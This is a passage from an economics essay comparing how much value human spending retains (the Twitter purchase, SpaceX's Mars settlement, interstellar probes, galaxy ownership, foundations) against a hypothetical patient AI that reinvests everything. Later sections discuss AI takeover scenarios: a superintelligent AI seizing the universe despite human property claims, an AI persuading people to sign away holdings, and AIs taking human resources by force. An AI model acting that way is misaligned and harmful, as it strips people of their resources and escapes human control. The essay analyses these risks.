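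SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, which made the 5% worth about $88 billion. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the research firm Morningstar valued the whole company at only $780 billion, less than half of what that price implied. Chowdhury's figures for Musk's stake in mid-August implied a company worth about $1.87 trillion.

| Date and basis | Value of the buyers' shares | Retained value |
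|---|---|---|
| October 2022, price paid | $33.5 billion | 1.00 |
| March 2025, merger with xAI | $33 billion | 0.99 |
| June 2026, SpaceX offer price | $88 billion | 2.63 |
| June 2026, Morningstar's estimate | $39 billion | 1.16 |
| August 2026, market price | About $94 billion | About 2.8 |

The March 2025 figure deserves little trust, because Musk controlled both companies and no outside buyer set the price. The later figures are real prices or independent estimates, but they are for SpaceX and are little help in judging X. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026) compares the results with Musk's pitch to investors, in which he promised revenue of $26.4 billion by 2028. In 2025, X and xAI's chatbot Grok together brought in $3.2 billion, whereas Twitter had earned $4.5 billion from advertising alone in 2021. Musk had also predicted that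 the platform's premium service would have 69 million subscribers by 2025, but it had 4.4 million by March 2026.

The platform lost much of its business under Musk, and SpaceX's other shareholders helped to make up the loss by accepting a smaller share of their own company. Musk was SpaceX's largest shareholder, so part of his gain on X came from his own stake in SpaceX, and his true retained value is lower than the table shows. For humans as a group, the transfer between shareholders cancels out. The cost to them is what Twitter would have been worth under an owner who only wanted profit, minus what X is worth now, and neither value has a market price.

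A retained value above 1 can still mean falling behind. If capital had returned 30% a year, as in the earlier examples, each dollar would have grown to about $2.96 between the purchase and the SpaceX share sale. The buyers' $2.63 would have been 89% of what a patient AI had made from the same dollar. Using Morningstar's estimate, the buyers would have had 39%.

The purchase of Twitter shows that buying an institution can preserve much more of the money than paying for persuasion does. But it is a poor guide to how much a typical buyer would keep, because few people who spend money on influence own a rocket company that can absorb what they bought.

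### Admiration, death and arms races

Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. In the conversation with Patel and Trammell, he argued that people usually accumulate a fortune because they want their peers and community to admire them, and that they then "buy a bunch of stuff." Past titans of industry, for example, built libraries. He accepted that someone who did want wealth for its own sake would keep investing, but said that preferences don't usually work that way.

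Andrew Carnegie fits both accounts. Carroll notes that Carnegie promised himself he would retire at a certain level of wealth, but did not when he reached it. He also gave away over 90% of his fortune before he died.

How much a late burst of spending matters depends on how long the fortune has grown and how fast. Suppose that an owner reinvests everything for T years at a return r, then parts with 90% of the fortune and retains nothing from it. The remaining tenth is what the owner would have had after reinvesting a constant share of income equal to

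1 − ln(10)/(rT).

With a 7% return over 40 years, that share is only 18%, so Imas's titans would hardly count as savers. With a 30% return, it is 81%. When returns are high, people give up much less by ending life as Carnegie did, as long as the spending comes at the end.

Patel replied that the titans gave their money away because they were dying. By then, many cared less about their children having the money than they had about the game of making it, so they left it to a trust. If people lived much longer, or could set up trusts that kept making money for them, they would have less reason to stop. Doubling the 40 years to 80 raises the 81% to 90%. Patel also thought that a few such people would be enough to shape the whole economy, and Imas said he had no answer to that.

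Trammell added that exceptions to Imas's rule already exist. Some people would have liked to live forever and fill the universe with monuments to themselves, and in his view they failed to take over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. He also pointed out that people can want wealth without valuing it for its own sake. Those who care about politics, philosophy or religion may enter an arms race to shape society and people's beliefs, and each side then has a reason to keep accumulating as long as its rivals do.

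An arms race is a less reliable reason to save than love of money, though, because the rivals eventually have to spend what they saved. Money spent on advertisements or missionaries is gone, and much of it only cancels out the other side's spending. If human factions competed this way while patient AIs stayed out and reinvested, the AIs would gain a share of wealth from every faction. An AI that wanted to influence human beliefs would also have to spend, and would lose some of its advantage as a saver.

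## A privately funded settlement on Mars

Elon Musk says he wants his fortune in order to pay for a settlement on Mars. He described the plan in a 2016 speech that he later published as a paper. According to The Daily Grail's *Elon Musk is Accumulating Assets Purely to Fund His Dream*, he wrote that "the main reason I am personally accumulating assets is in order to fund this." But in 2018 he intended only about half his money for a self-sustaining Martian city and the other half for problems on Earth, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk reaffirms pledge to build human colony on Mars*.

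Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, similarly told an interviewer in 2018 that the only way he could see to use so much money was to turn his Amazon winnings into space travel. Fortune (2024) reports that he would love to see a trillion people living in the solar system and thinks today's rocket companies are building infrastructure for later generations.

Both men have expansive goals, since there is no obvious point at which more money would stop helping to build a city on another planet or reach a population of a trillion. How much of the money they would retain depends on what they buy. So far Musk has bought rockets, satellites and data centres, but no part of a settlement.

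### What SpaceX earns and where the money goes

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, divides its finances among three businesses. The figures for 2025 are as follows:

| Business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (launches and new rockets) | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
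| Connectivity (mainly Starlink satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion |
| AI (data centres, the chatbot Grok and X) | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |

Starship, the very large reusable rocket that SpaceX wants to use to reach Mars, is the closest thing to a Mars business in these accounts, which don't list Mars separately. The company spent $3.0 billion on Starship research and development in 2025 and has invested more than $15 billion in it overall. AI accounted for 61% of capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the computing power this spending provides goes to other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

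SpaceX has grown quickly since then. *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* (Williams, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, up 161% from a year earlier, and a profit of $4.4 billion. Capital spending that quarter exceeded revenue by $5 billion (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion*, 2026). With help from outside investors, SpaceX was therefore investing even more heavily than a patient AI would.

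Investors valued SpaceX at about $1.75 trillion when it sold shares in June, but they probably attributed very little of that value to its plans for Mars. The company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, 93% of it in AI, and left out Martian transport, energy and manufacturing because those industries do not yet exist.

### The timetable and Musk's pay

In 2016 Musk hoped to send a cargo capsule to Mars as early as 2018 and to launch people in 2024, according to Fortune (2016). Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX was aiming for uncrewed cargo flights as early as 2028 and had given no date for a settlement. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030.

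One obstacle is that Starship must refuel in orbit before it can go to Mars. By June 2026, SpaceX had moved about five tonnes of propellant between tanks in space but had not yet attempted a full refuelling.

Musk's pay now depends partly on the settlement. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him 1 billion shares in 15 equal parts. He receives each part only if SpaceX reaches a set market value, up to $7.5 trillion, and he establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People*, 2026). He must also still be working for the company. The shares were worth $165 billion at a late-June price, and Fortune (2026) estimated that they could be worth $600 billion or more at the highest target.

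The award is a weaker incentive to settle Mars than it looks. Musk is 55, so if the colony took 40 years, he would have to stay in his job until he was 95. He would also gain nothing from a colony that bankrupted the company. He can already vote 1.3 billion restricted shares, apparently including those in the award, so it increases his control of SpaceX even if nobody ever goes to Mars.

### Satellites and Starship

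SpaceX says it raised over $9 billion from shareholders to build its launch and satellite businesses. Connectivity alone made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and valued at 20 times that profit, it would be worth $88 billion. SpaceX also reinvested its earnings, so it spent more than shareholders put in. Even if it had spent $50 billion, the retained value would be about 1.8, well above 1, the figure for an ordinary investment.

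New spending on launches and satellites is unlikely to do so well. SpaceX's monthly revenue per Starlink subscriber fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026 as it expanded abroad and added cheaper plans. A calculation based on SpaceX, the most successful rocket company, also leaves out the founders of other rocket companies who lost their money. A retained value of about 1 is a more reasonable assumption for new spending.

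Even SpaceX took a long time to succeed. It started in 2002, and its launch business did not make steady earnings, before costs such as depreciation, until 2018. If capital returned 30% a year, compounded continuously, a dollar invested at the start would have to become about $122 over those 16 years to match other investments. Better AI engineers might shorten the wait, but a founder in a fast-growing economy would have to be faster than SpaceX was.

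Starship has both commercial and settlement uses. SpaceX's existing rockets cannot carry its next generation of satellites, and the company thinks data centres in orbit will need Starship's cheaper flights. Starship can put satellites into low orbits without refuelling, so refuelling is mainly for the Moon and Mars. NASA is a paying customer for that too, because it plans to land astronauts on the Moon in a version of Starship.

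Suppose 80% of the money spent on Starship buys things the satellite business would have wanted anyway, and keeps its full value if the rocket succeeds. Suppose the other 20% keeps a quarter of its value through lunar contracts. A successful Starship then retains 85 cents of each dollar spent (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). If there is also a one-in-five chance that it never becomes economical and leaves only factories and launch pads worth 10 cents per dollar spent, the average is 70 cents. The 80/20 split between satellites and distant travel is a guess, and an even split would lower the average to 52 cents.

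### The cost of a city and what it could sell

Musk's paper set a target price of about $200,000 per person for moving to Mars, roughly the price of an American house at the time. At that price, a million people would pay $200 billion in total. In 2019 he estimated that a self-sustaining city would need about a million tonnes of cargo and cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion.

Launch costs give a rough check on that range. SpaceX cites NASA figures of $18,500 per kilogram to orbit for the historical average and $1,400 for Falcon Heavy. It wants Starship to cost at least 99% less than the historical average, which means $185 or less. Cargo bound for Mars also needs propellant. If SpaceX has to lift seven tonnes into orbit for every tonne it lands, delivering a million tonnes would cost about $1.3 trillion at Starship's target price and $9.8 trillion at Falcon Heavy's. To do it for $100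 billion, SpaceX would have to reach orbit for about $14 per kilogram. These estimates exclude the cost of buying the cargo and keeping people alive on Mars.

If investors wanted a 7% return on $1.3 trillion, the settlement would have to pay them $91 billion a year, or $91,000 for each of a million settlers. If the investment were $100 billion, the settlement would owe $7,000 per settler each year, which a productive town could perhaps manage.

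The engineer Robert Zubrin has argued since the 1990s that a Mars settlement could pay for itself. The best-known export he proposed is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that nuclear reactors use. Deuterium makes up about five times as much of the hydrogen on Mars as it does on Earth, and he put its price at around $10,000 a kilogram. He also expected settlers to sell inventions, because a shortage of workers would force them to automate.

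Deuterium sales could not repay a large debt. At Zubrin's price of $10,000 per kilogram, raising $91 billion a year would mean selling 9,100 tonnes, far more than the world uses, and the price would collapse long before sales reached that level. Inventions would cost almost nothing to send to Earth, but inventors can work on Earth without first paying for the trip, and capable AI would make their ideas less scarce. Mars would also have to compete with the Moon, which is much closer and where SpaceX wants to build mines, satellite factories and an electromagnetic launcher.

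A transport company could make money from a settlement that never repaid its founders. Fortune (2016) reports that Musk wanted SpaceX to be "the Union Pacific of Mars", referring to the American railway. If settlers sold their houses to buy tickets, SpaceX would profit and the settlers would bear the loss. Humanity would still have used up the fuel, equipment and labour.

### When the settlement could grow by itself

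A settlement can grow without exporting anything. Let K be the value of its buildings and machines, and let a be what they produce each year per dollar of value. Settlers consume an amount c per dollar, another amount d wears out, and a funder sends supplies worth F. The settlement's capital then changes each year by

(a − c − d)K + F.

The settlement starts to grow from its own output when a exceeds c + d. If a − c − d is −10%, a funder who sends $10 billion a year can maintain a settlement worth $100 billion, but it will shrink if the supplies stop. If a − c − d is +5%, the settlement doubles about every 14 years without outside help.

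Musk's stricter test is whether the settlement would survive if ships stopped coming. To pass, it would have to make everything essential to survival, including medicines and computer chips. A settlement could grow for decades before it could do that. Suppose it had $1 trillion of capital, replaced 10% of it each year and made 95% of the replacements locally. It would still import $5 billion of parts a year, which one very rich donor could pay for.

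Growth of this kind counts as reinvestment if the funder owns the factories. A patient AI on Earth may also leave all its money invested for centuries, but Martian factories are a less flexible investment. Their owner could use them to build more on Mars, or perhaps ships for a journey to another star, but could pay for something on Earth only by finding a buyer for the factories or their exports.

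How much value the funder retains depends mostly on the wait. Musk's paper suggested that full self-sufficiency would take 40 to 100 years from the first voyages. Take 40 years, and suppose that the settlement pays nothing before then but is finally worth what it cost. With a 7% return on other investments and a 2% yearly risk of losing everything, a dollar spent at the start retains

exp(−(0.07 + 0.02) × 40) = 0.027,

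or about 3 cents. To retain its full value, the settlement would have to end up worth 37 times its cost. Money spent later does better because it waits less, so a dollar spent in year 20 retains about 17 cents.

Faster economic growth makes a long wait much worse, but robots could also build a city sooner. Fortune reports that Tesla's humanoid robots may be among the first cargo. If they cut the wait to five years while other investments returned 30%, the first dollar would retain 20 cents of its value.

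| Spending | Main assumptions | Retained value |
|---|---|---|
| Launches and satellites | New projects earn ordinary returns | About 1 |
| Starship | 80% serves satellites; one-in-five chance of failure | About 0.7 |
| Settlement | 40-year wait, 7% returns elsewhere | About 0.03 |
| Settlement built by robots | 5-year wait, 30% returns elsewhere | About 0.2 |
| Settlement in a fast-growing economy | 40-year wait, 30% returns elsewhere | Almost 0 |

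### Who would control it

The settlement estimates assume that the funder still controls the city when it becomes valuable. That would be a fair assumption for as long as the city needed supplies from Earth, because SpaceX would own the ships and probably the communications, and Musk controls SpaceX. His ten-vote shares become ordinary shares if he sells them, but he can pass them to relatives and certain trusts without losing the extra votes.

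A company that can stop the supply ships has great power over settlers who would die without them. Once the settlers can live without imports, they can refuse to pay rent or dividends, and an owner on Earth would find it very hard to force them. The funder's control therefore weakens as the city goes from losing money to being able to pay. Investors in the Virginia Company, which founded Jamestown in 1607, lost their money. The English Crown took over the colony in 1624, and the colony kept growing.

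SpaceX has suggested that settlers should govern themselves. In Starlink's 2020 terms of service, it asked customers to recognise Mars as a free planet over which no government on Earth has authority. That probably conflicts with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. The clause concerned disputes over internet service and did not give settlers any property.

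If there is an even chance that the settlers take over the city when it becomes self-sufficient, the value the funder can expect to retain halves. The value humanity retains does not, because the settlers gain what the funder loses, as with school fees. But if robots did most of the work and an AI managed them, the new owner might not be human, and humanity could lose the city too.

### A monument with running costs

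A sceptic could call the settlement a monument. A statue costs little to maintain, but a Martian city would need air, power and spare parts every year, and its main product would be the founder's satisfaction that it exists. Early spending retains about 3 cents of value on the dollar, slightly less than the 5 cents for the bronze statue considered earlier.

One reply is that trying to reach Mars created a profitable industry. SpaceX says Starlink grew out of its efforts to settle other planets and its realisation that it would soon have more launch capacity than customers could use. In 2025, 86% of the mass it put into orbit was its own. It also says the goal helps it attract and keep engineers. A company selling shares has a strong incentive to tell this story, and the US government deserves some of the credit, since federal agencies provided about a fifth of revenue in 2025. Still, an owner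 who cared only about profit might well have given up during the 16 years before the launch business made steady earnings.

The reply works for money that SpaceX has already spent. It does much less to justify the settlement, because SpaceX earned its profits from customers on Earth without landing anything on Mars. A city might lead to another business like Starlink, but nobody has yet said convincingly what that business would be. Musk's missed deadlines have probably helped him financially, since each delay left more money in businesses that earn a return.

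According to its accounts, SpaceX put about $23.7 billion into capital spending and Starship research in 2025. If the AI and Starlink spending kept its full value, a generous assumption given the AI losses, and the rest kept 70%, the total kept 91% of its value. If the company later spent half its budget on the early years of a settlement, that share would fall to about 47%. Musk owns a little under half of SpaceX, so other shareholders would bear more than half of the loss.

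## Ownership of other stars and galaxies

A Martian city makes a poor investment because it would need supplies for decades and have little to sell. A von Neumann probe, the self-copying spacecraft that Patel described, would need neither supplies nor customers. After reaching a star, it would mine an asteroid or a small planet and build solar collectors and factories, which would make more factories and more probes. An owner who kept control of the probe and its copies would gain a star system for the price of one launch. Someone who wanted to settle space and someone who only wanted a good return might then buy the same probe.

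### What a star is worth to an investor

The nearest unclaimed resources are in our solar system. *How to Make the Future Better*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that they could provide about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that a country or company that seized them could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly argues that Earth's whole economy could not compete with the owner of a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star.

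Other stars offer prizes of a similar size after a longer wait. Suppose that a star will be worth K times what it cost to send the probe, and that other investments return r a year, compounded continuously. The investor breaks even if the wait is no longer than

ln(K)/r.

If K is a billion and r is 30%, the longest acceptable wait is 69 years. A probe flying at half the speed of light would cover about 35 light-years in that time, ignoring the years it needs to build an industry on arrival. Several hundred stars are that close. If r is 1%, the investor can wait about 2,070 years and reach stars 1,000 light-years away.

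The size of the payoff, K, matters much less than r, the annual return on investments at home. Raising K from a billion to a trillion adds only 23 years to the acceptable wait when r is 30%. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 5 million years to get there. Even if K were a billion, that trip would be worthwhile only if other investments returned less than about 0.0004% a year.

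Nearby stars could therefore be good investments in a fast-growing economy, but other galaxies would become good investments only after growth at home had almost stopped. That might not take long, because an economy growing at 30% a year would need about a century to go from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

These sums assume that the star will still be unclaimed when the probe arrives. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what happens when many settlers race for the same stars and nobody can enforce a claim in advance. In his model, settlers send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars. The first seed to land owns the oasis. Its colony grows until it has resources R, then spends them on new seeds that cost C each. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way, so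 the colony must launch A of them for one to survive. Leaving out the cost of the launch site, the number that survive is

R/(C × A).

At the front of the wave of settlement, an average of one seed per colony survives to found a new colony. If two usually survived, a colony could launch a little earlier, with less to spend, or aim at more distant stars, and still replace itself. Colonies that did so would pull ahead and become the new front, and this would continue until no surplus was left. Each colony at the front therefore grows enormously and then spends all it has to replace itself.

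Settlers in this race would use almost any amount of resources to make their seeds tougher. If a seed faces the same risk on every stretch of the journey, doubling its toughness reduces the average number of seeds needed for one to survive to the square root of the original number. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth the same as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

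A frontier colony reinvests everything and keeps the full value of its investment, but it never gets richer. It also has no flexible influence, because it would lose its place at the front if it diverted resources to anything else.

Hanson also found that settlers would have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns kept up with the wave, meaning they would not mind how late those returns came. In his model, settlers at the front are patient because the race leaves impatient ones behind, whether they are human or not. An AI's patience, by contrast, comes from how someone designed or trained it. Humans who wanted to stay at the front would have to give up nearly all consumption.

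Hanson also found that settlers who faced a constant risk in flight would not launch until growth at home had begun to slow. He inferred that they would stay in our solar system until economic growth, which has sped up over history, slowed. This agrees with the investor's calculation, since a factory that doubles every few years is worth more at home than on a long voyage.

The bleak part of the model depends on the race lasting for many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many chances to work. Long-range settlement takes few generations and limited resources. One solar system probably has enough matter and energy to send a probe to every galaxy that anyone can still reach. If settlers did that, selection would have much less time to turn them into Hanson's frontier colonists.

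The value of spending more energy also depends on how much speed it adds. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. The faster probe would arrive two weeks earlier on a journey of 4.2 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, and about 9 million years earlier on a journey of a billion light-years. If the first to arrive gets everything, even a two-week lead could be worth spending most of one's resources. If claims were decided before launch, arriving earlier would be worth little, and settlers could use the energy for their own consumption.

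Whether settlers burn their resources depends largely on whether they can agree on ownership first. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the character of our descendants in space would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Goals that can use a whole galaxy

Few people today could say what they would do with a galaxy. Food, housing and medical care for everyone on Earth would take a tiny part of one star's energy output. But some goals are achieved in proportion to the resources used, so the thousandth galaxy is worth as much as the first.

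Long life could be a goal that requires accumulating resources. If people could live as minds running on computers, each year of life would use some energy, and someone with twice the energy could live about twice as long. Another person might want as many happy beings as possible to exist. A collector might want to own galaxies, as people now own paintings, and would not have to use them up.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a present-day example of the second goal in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Total utilitarians judge the world by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, so by that standard the smaller families of the last two centuries have arguably been an enormous loss. A total utilitarian could find a use for every planet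 that might support another happy population.

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about the scale of this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean tens of trillions fewer lives.

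Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction would waste all of it. By his estimate, a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

Bostrom's conclusion assumes that the stars will still be available after the delay. In Hanson's race, a settler who waited a thousand years would find them taken. A person with a goal of this kind therefore has reason to want secure property rights, both to protect their share and to make it safe to wait.

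Waiting also helps someone who is unsure what to want. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people agree about health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement may end once people can pursue their ultimate goals directly. A life designed for the most pleasure could look very different from one designed to satisfy the most preferences, and supporters of one might see the other as worthless. Advanced AI could let people do the equivalent of millions of years of reflection before choosing.

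An unused galaxy could still serve any of these goals. Once its owner has burned its fuel to run a particular kind of mind, nobody can use that fuel for anything else. So the owner invests by claiming and holding the galaxy, and consumes by using it for what they wanted.

### The allocation in *AI 2040*

Some writers have begun designing the property rights that would make waiting safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group describes its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly control AI chips, hold AI at about the level of the best human minds for several years, and use that time to make it trustworthy.

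An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover what follows. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text. They worried that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, everyone alive receives a claim on space, which they can sell, including for assets on Earth. One reader of *AI 2040* put the average claim at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. That region holds about as much ordinary matter as 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, so the average person would own about two. Owners could do as they liked with them, subject to rules such as a ban on slavery and torture. According to the supplement, defining those two terms precisely may require help from superintelligent AI.

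There are also several possible ways to keep the first owners from deciding everything. People might have to wait before selling, though the supplement describes this as somewhat paternalistic. A tenth of the resources might go to people who had behaved altruistically. Governments might release the claims in stages, 10% now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on.

Releasing claims in stages would reduce the reward for being rich when superintelligence arrives. How this affected the contest between humans and a patient AI would depend on how the claims were allocated. If governments auctioned the later claims, whoever had saved most in the meantime would be best placed to win them, which favours the AI. If they gave everyone an equal share each time, saving would make no difference, but a group with more members would receive more. As one critic's readers pointed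 out, people could then gain by copying themselves. AIs can be copied far more easily than people. The critic suggested treating all the copies of a person as one claimant.

It isn't clear how many people would sell. The same reader of *AI 2040* doubted that there was enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority. Some arithmetic supports this. The world's assets are now worth about $500 trillion, so buyers who spent all of that on the claims could pay 10 billion people $50,000 each. In the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which would raise the maximum price to around $10 million. But everyone in the scenario also receives a dividend of $1.6 million a year by 2035, so even that price would equal only about six years' dividends.

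People might still sell their stars or galaxies for things that remain scarce on Earth, such as a house on a particular beach. Someone with satiable wants has no obvious use for two galaxies, so a buyer would only have to offer something they wanted slightly more.

### A case for claims that nobody can sell

A critic on an online forum accepts most of the plan but objects to letting people sell their claims. The critic argues that the rich would buy everyone else's claims, so the distribution of wealth in the decade when advanced AI arrived would permanently determine who owns the universe. The plan's proposers consider this tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards.

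The critic replies that owning more galaxies could give people longer lives, not just more luxuries. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if energy determines how long a person can live, the owner of a thousand would live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Most people soon have enough floor space, but it is much less obvious that they would ever have enough years of life.

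Expecting such an outcome could also do harm now. If people believed that whatever they owned when AI arrived would fix their place forever, they would have reason to take reckless risks and to oppose any safety measure that delayed their gains.

The critic therefore proposes that nobody should be able to sell a claim, use it as security for a loan or lease it for a thousand years. Similar laws already prevent people in most countries from selling their organs, and Americans from signing away their Social Security benefits. The critic cites post-Soviet Russia as a warning. The government there gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the economy.

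The Russian comparison is weaker than it looks because many of those sellers were poor and needed cash, whereas people in *AI 2040* would already have more income than they could easily spend. The critic admits that a ban on sales would also stop exchanges that both sides wanted. But over a very long time, the owner of two galaxies could make one bad sale, perhaps to a much cleverer buyer, and that sale would be permanent.

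A claim to a star or galaxy would retain much of its value even if it could not be sold, because the owner could still decide how to use the star or galaxy's energy and change that decision later. The claim would lose value mainly for someone who wanted to leave space alone and spend the proceeds of a sale on Earth.

The critic's other idea is to leave most of space unowned for now. Governments would first assign everything within 1,000 light-years. Later contests or public processes would assign the space beyond, one shell at a time, each 1,000 light-years thick. If matter were spread evenly, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first region, and the tenth 271 times as much, so later generations would decide who got almost everything. Little would be lost by waiting, because no probe could reach the tenth shell in under 9,000 years. But someone could launch a probe toward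 it without permission long before it was assigned.

### Whether anyone would respect the claims

In *On Owning Galaxies*, published six months before *AI 2040*, Simon Lermen attacked the idea of trading company shares for galaxies. He argued that property rights are entries in government databases and last only as long as somebody with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligent AI that could keep the universe for itself would have little reason to hand it to humans just because they owned it on paper.

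Having many AIs would not help much either. They might respect one another's property to avoid losses from fighting, but that agreement would not include humans. Even an AI that strictly followed human law could probably persuade people to sign away what they owned. And an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

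Alexander replied that this was one possible future among several. AI companies now try to train their models to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users and obey the law. If this worked, perhaps nobody would have the time or power to change the economic system during the transition, and money could stay valuable. He agreed that nobody would get anything if the AI were misaligned. His reply makes it plausible that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence, but owning distant galaxies would require those rights to last for millions of years.

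Even a very small yearly risk matters over such periods. For a claim to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of losing it must be no more than about 0.00007%. No government or legal system has lasted nearly that long.

Distance makes enforcement harder still. On Earth, the police can arrest a thief after the theft, but Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years. The enforcer would therefore have to travel with the settlers, as the paper's title suggests. Every probe could carry an AI that prevented its passengers from breaking the agreement, but someone would have to install it before the first launch, because nobody could catch up with a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

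*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the usual case for markets and democracy would largely survive transformative AI and the settlement of space, and that parts of it would become stronger. For example, it argues that markets would still allocate goods efficiently. That efficiency would give powerful agents a good reason to want property rights among themselves, but it does not answer Lermen's point that they could leave humans out.

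### When everything has an owner

Humans and AIs can grow richer together only while there is something left to acquire. The earlier formula for the ratio of human to AI wealth has no such limit, but one is easy to add. Let M be the factor by which a fully reinvested fortune grows before resources run out. If AIs reinvest everything and humans reinvest a share s_h, the ratio at the end equals the starting ratio multiplied by

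M^−(1 − s_h).

The result no longer depends on the rate of return, because faster growth widens the gap sooner but also ends sooner. The table assumes that humans start with 99% of the world's wealth and that wealth is proportional to resources.

| Growth before the limit (M) | Time at 30% a year | Final human share if humans reinvest 95% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 31 years | 98% | 94% | 50% |
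| A billionfold | 69 years | 97% | 61% | 0.3% |
| 10 trillionfold | 100 years | 96% | 20% | 0.003% |

The last row is roughly the growth from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's total output. Before the solar system was full, humans who reinvested 95% of their income would lose only about three percentage points of their share, while those who reinvested 50% would lose almost all of it.

Growth would continue beyond the solar system, but much more slowly. Settlers who spread outwards at a constant speed v fill a sphere of radius vt after t years. Its volume is proportional to t³, so it grows at a yearly rate of 3/t. This rate is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Once the settlers' probes travel close to the speed of light, saving more cannot raise it.

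In this period, each side's share would depend more on where it arrived first than on how much it saved. A human colony that promptly sent its probes onward could consume nearly everything else it had without slowing its expansion, provided that probes took few resources to build and launch. It would fall behind only if the AI used its extra savings to make faster or tougher probes, as in Hanson's race, and no agreement divided the territory.

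Settlers would eventually run out of new galaxies to claim. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and most of those that telescopes can see are already out of reach of any probe. Once every reachable galaxy had an owner, building another probe would be consumption, unless it moved resources that someone already owned to a more useful place.

Saving would change too, because an AI that left its fuel unburned would only have the same amount later. Suppose that humans and AIs each own 100 units of fuel, and that humans use one unit a century while the AIs use none. After 5,000 years, humans own only a third of the remaining fuel. But they have already benefited from 50 units, and the AIs will never get more than 100. The gap could still be dangerous if the AIs used their larger reserve to take the humans' fuel by force.

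Peaceful trade could also keep reducing the human share after growth ended. Impatient people would want to sell distant claims to pay for a richer life now, and a patient AI would be the natural buyer. If humans sold 1% of their remaining claims every century, they would own 37% of their original holding after 10,000 years and less than 0.01% after 100,000. A ban on selling claims, proposed to protect poor people from rich ones, would also prevent this.

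## Philanthropic foundations that spend down and those that accumulate

A charitable foundation has to decide how quickly to spend what its founder gave it. It grows if its payout rate, the share of its assets that it spends each year, is below the return on its investments, and shrinks if the rate is above that return. Grants have a retained value of 0 for the foundation, whatever good they do. A foundation therefore resembles an investor if it spends slowly and a consumer if it spends quickly. The Gates Foundation plans to spend everything by 2045, whereas Benjamin Franklin left two cities money he wanted to grow for 200 years.

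### The Gates Foundation's last twenty years

When Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started their foundation in 2000, its charter set it to close several decades after their deaths. In May 2025 Gates moved the closing date to 31 December 2045. He writes in *My new deadline* that the foundation gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years and that he expects it to spend more than $200 billion in the next 20. The money will come from its endowment, then $77 billion, and from 99% of his remaining fortune, which AP's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025) valued at about $107 billion.

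Gates's main reason for spending down is that people need help now. He quotes Carnegie's line that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", and says he doesn't want to hold on to money that could be helping someone. He also thinks a fixed closing date gives the foundation's partners more certainty. In the Gates Foundation's *Our story*, he adds that philanthropy is at its best when "time bound".

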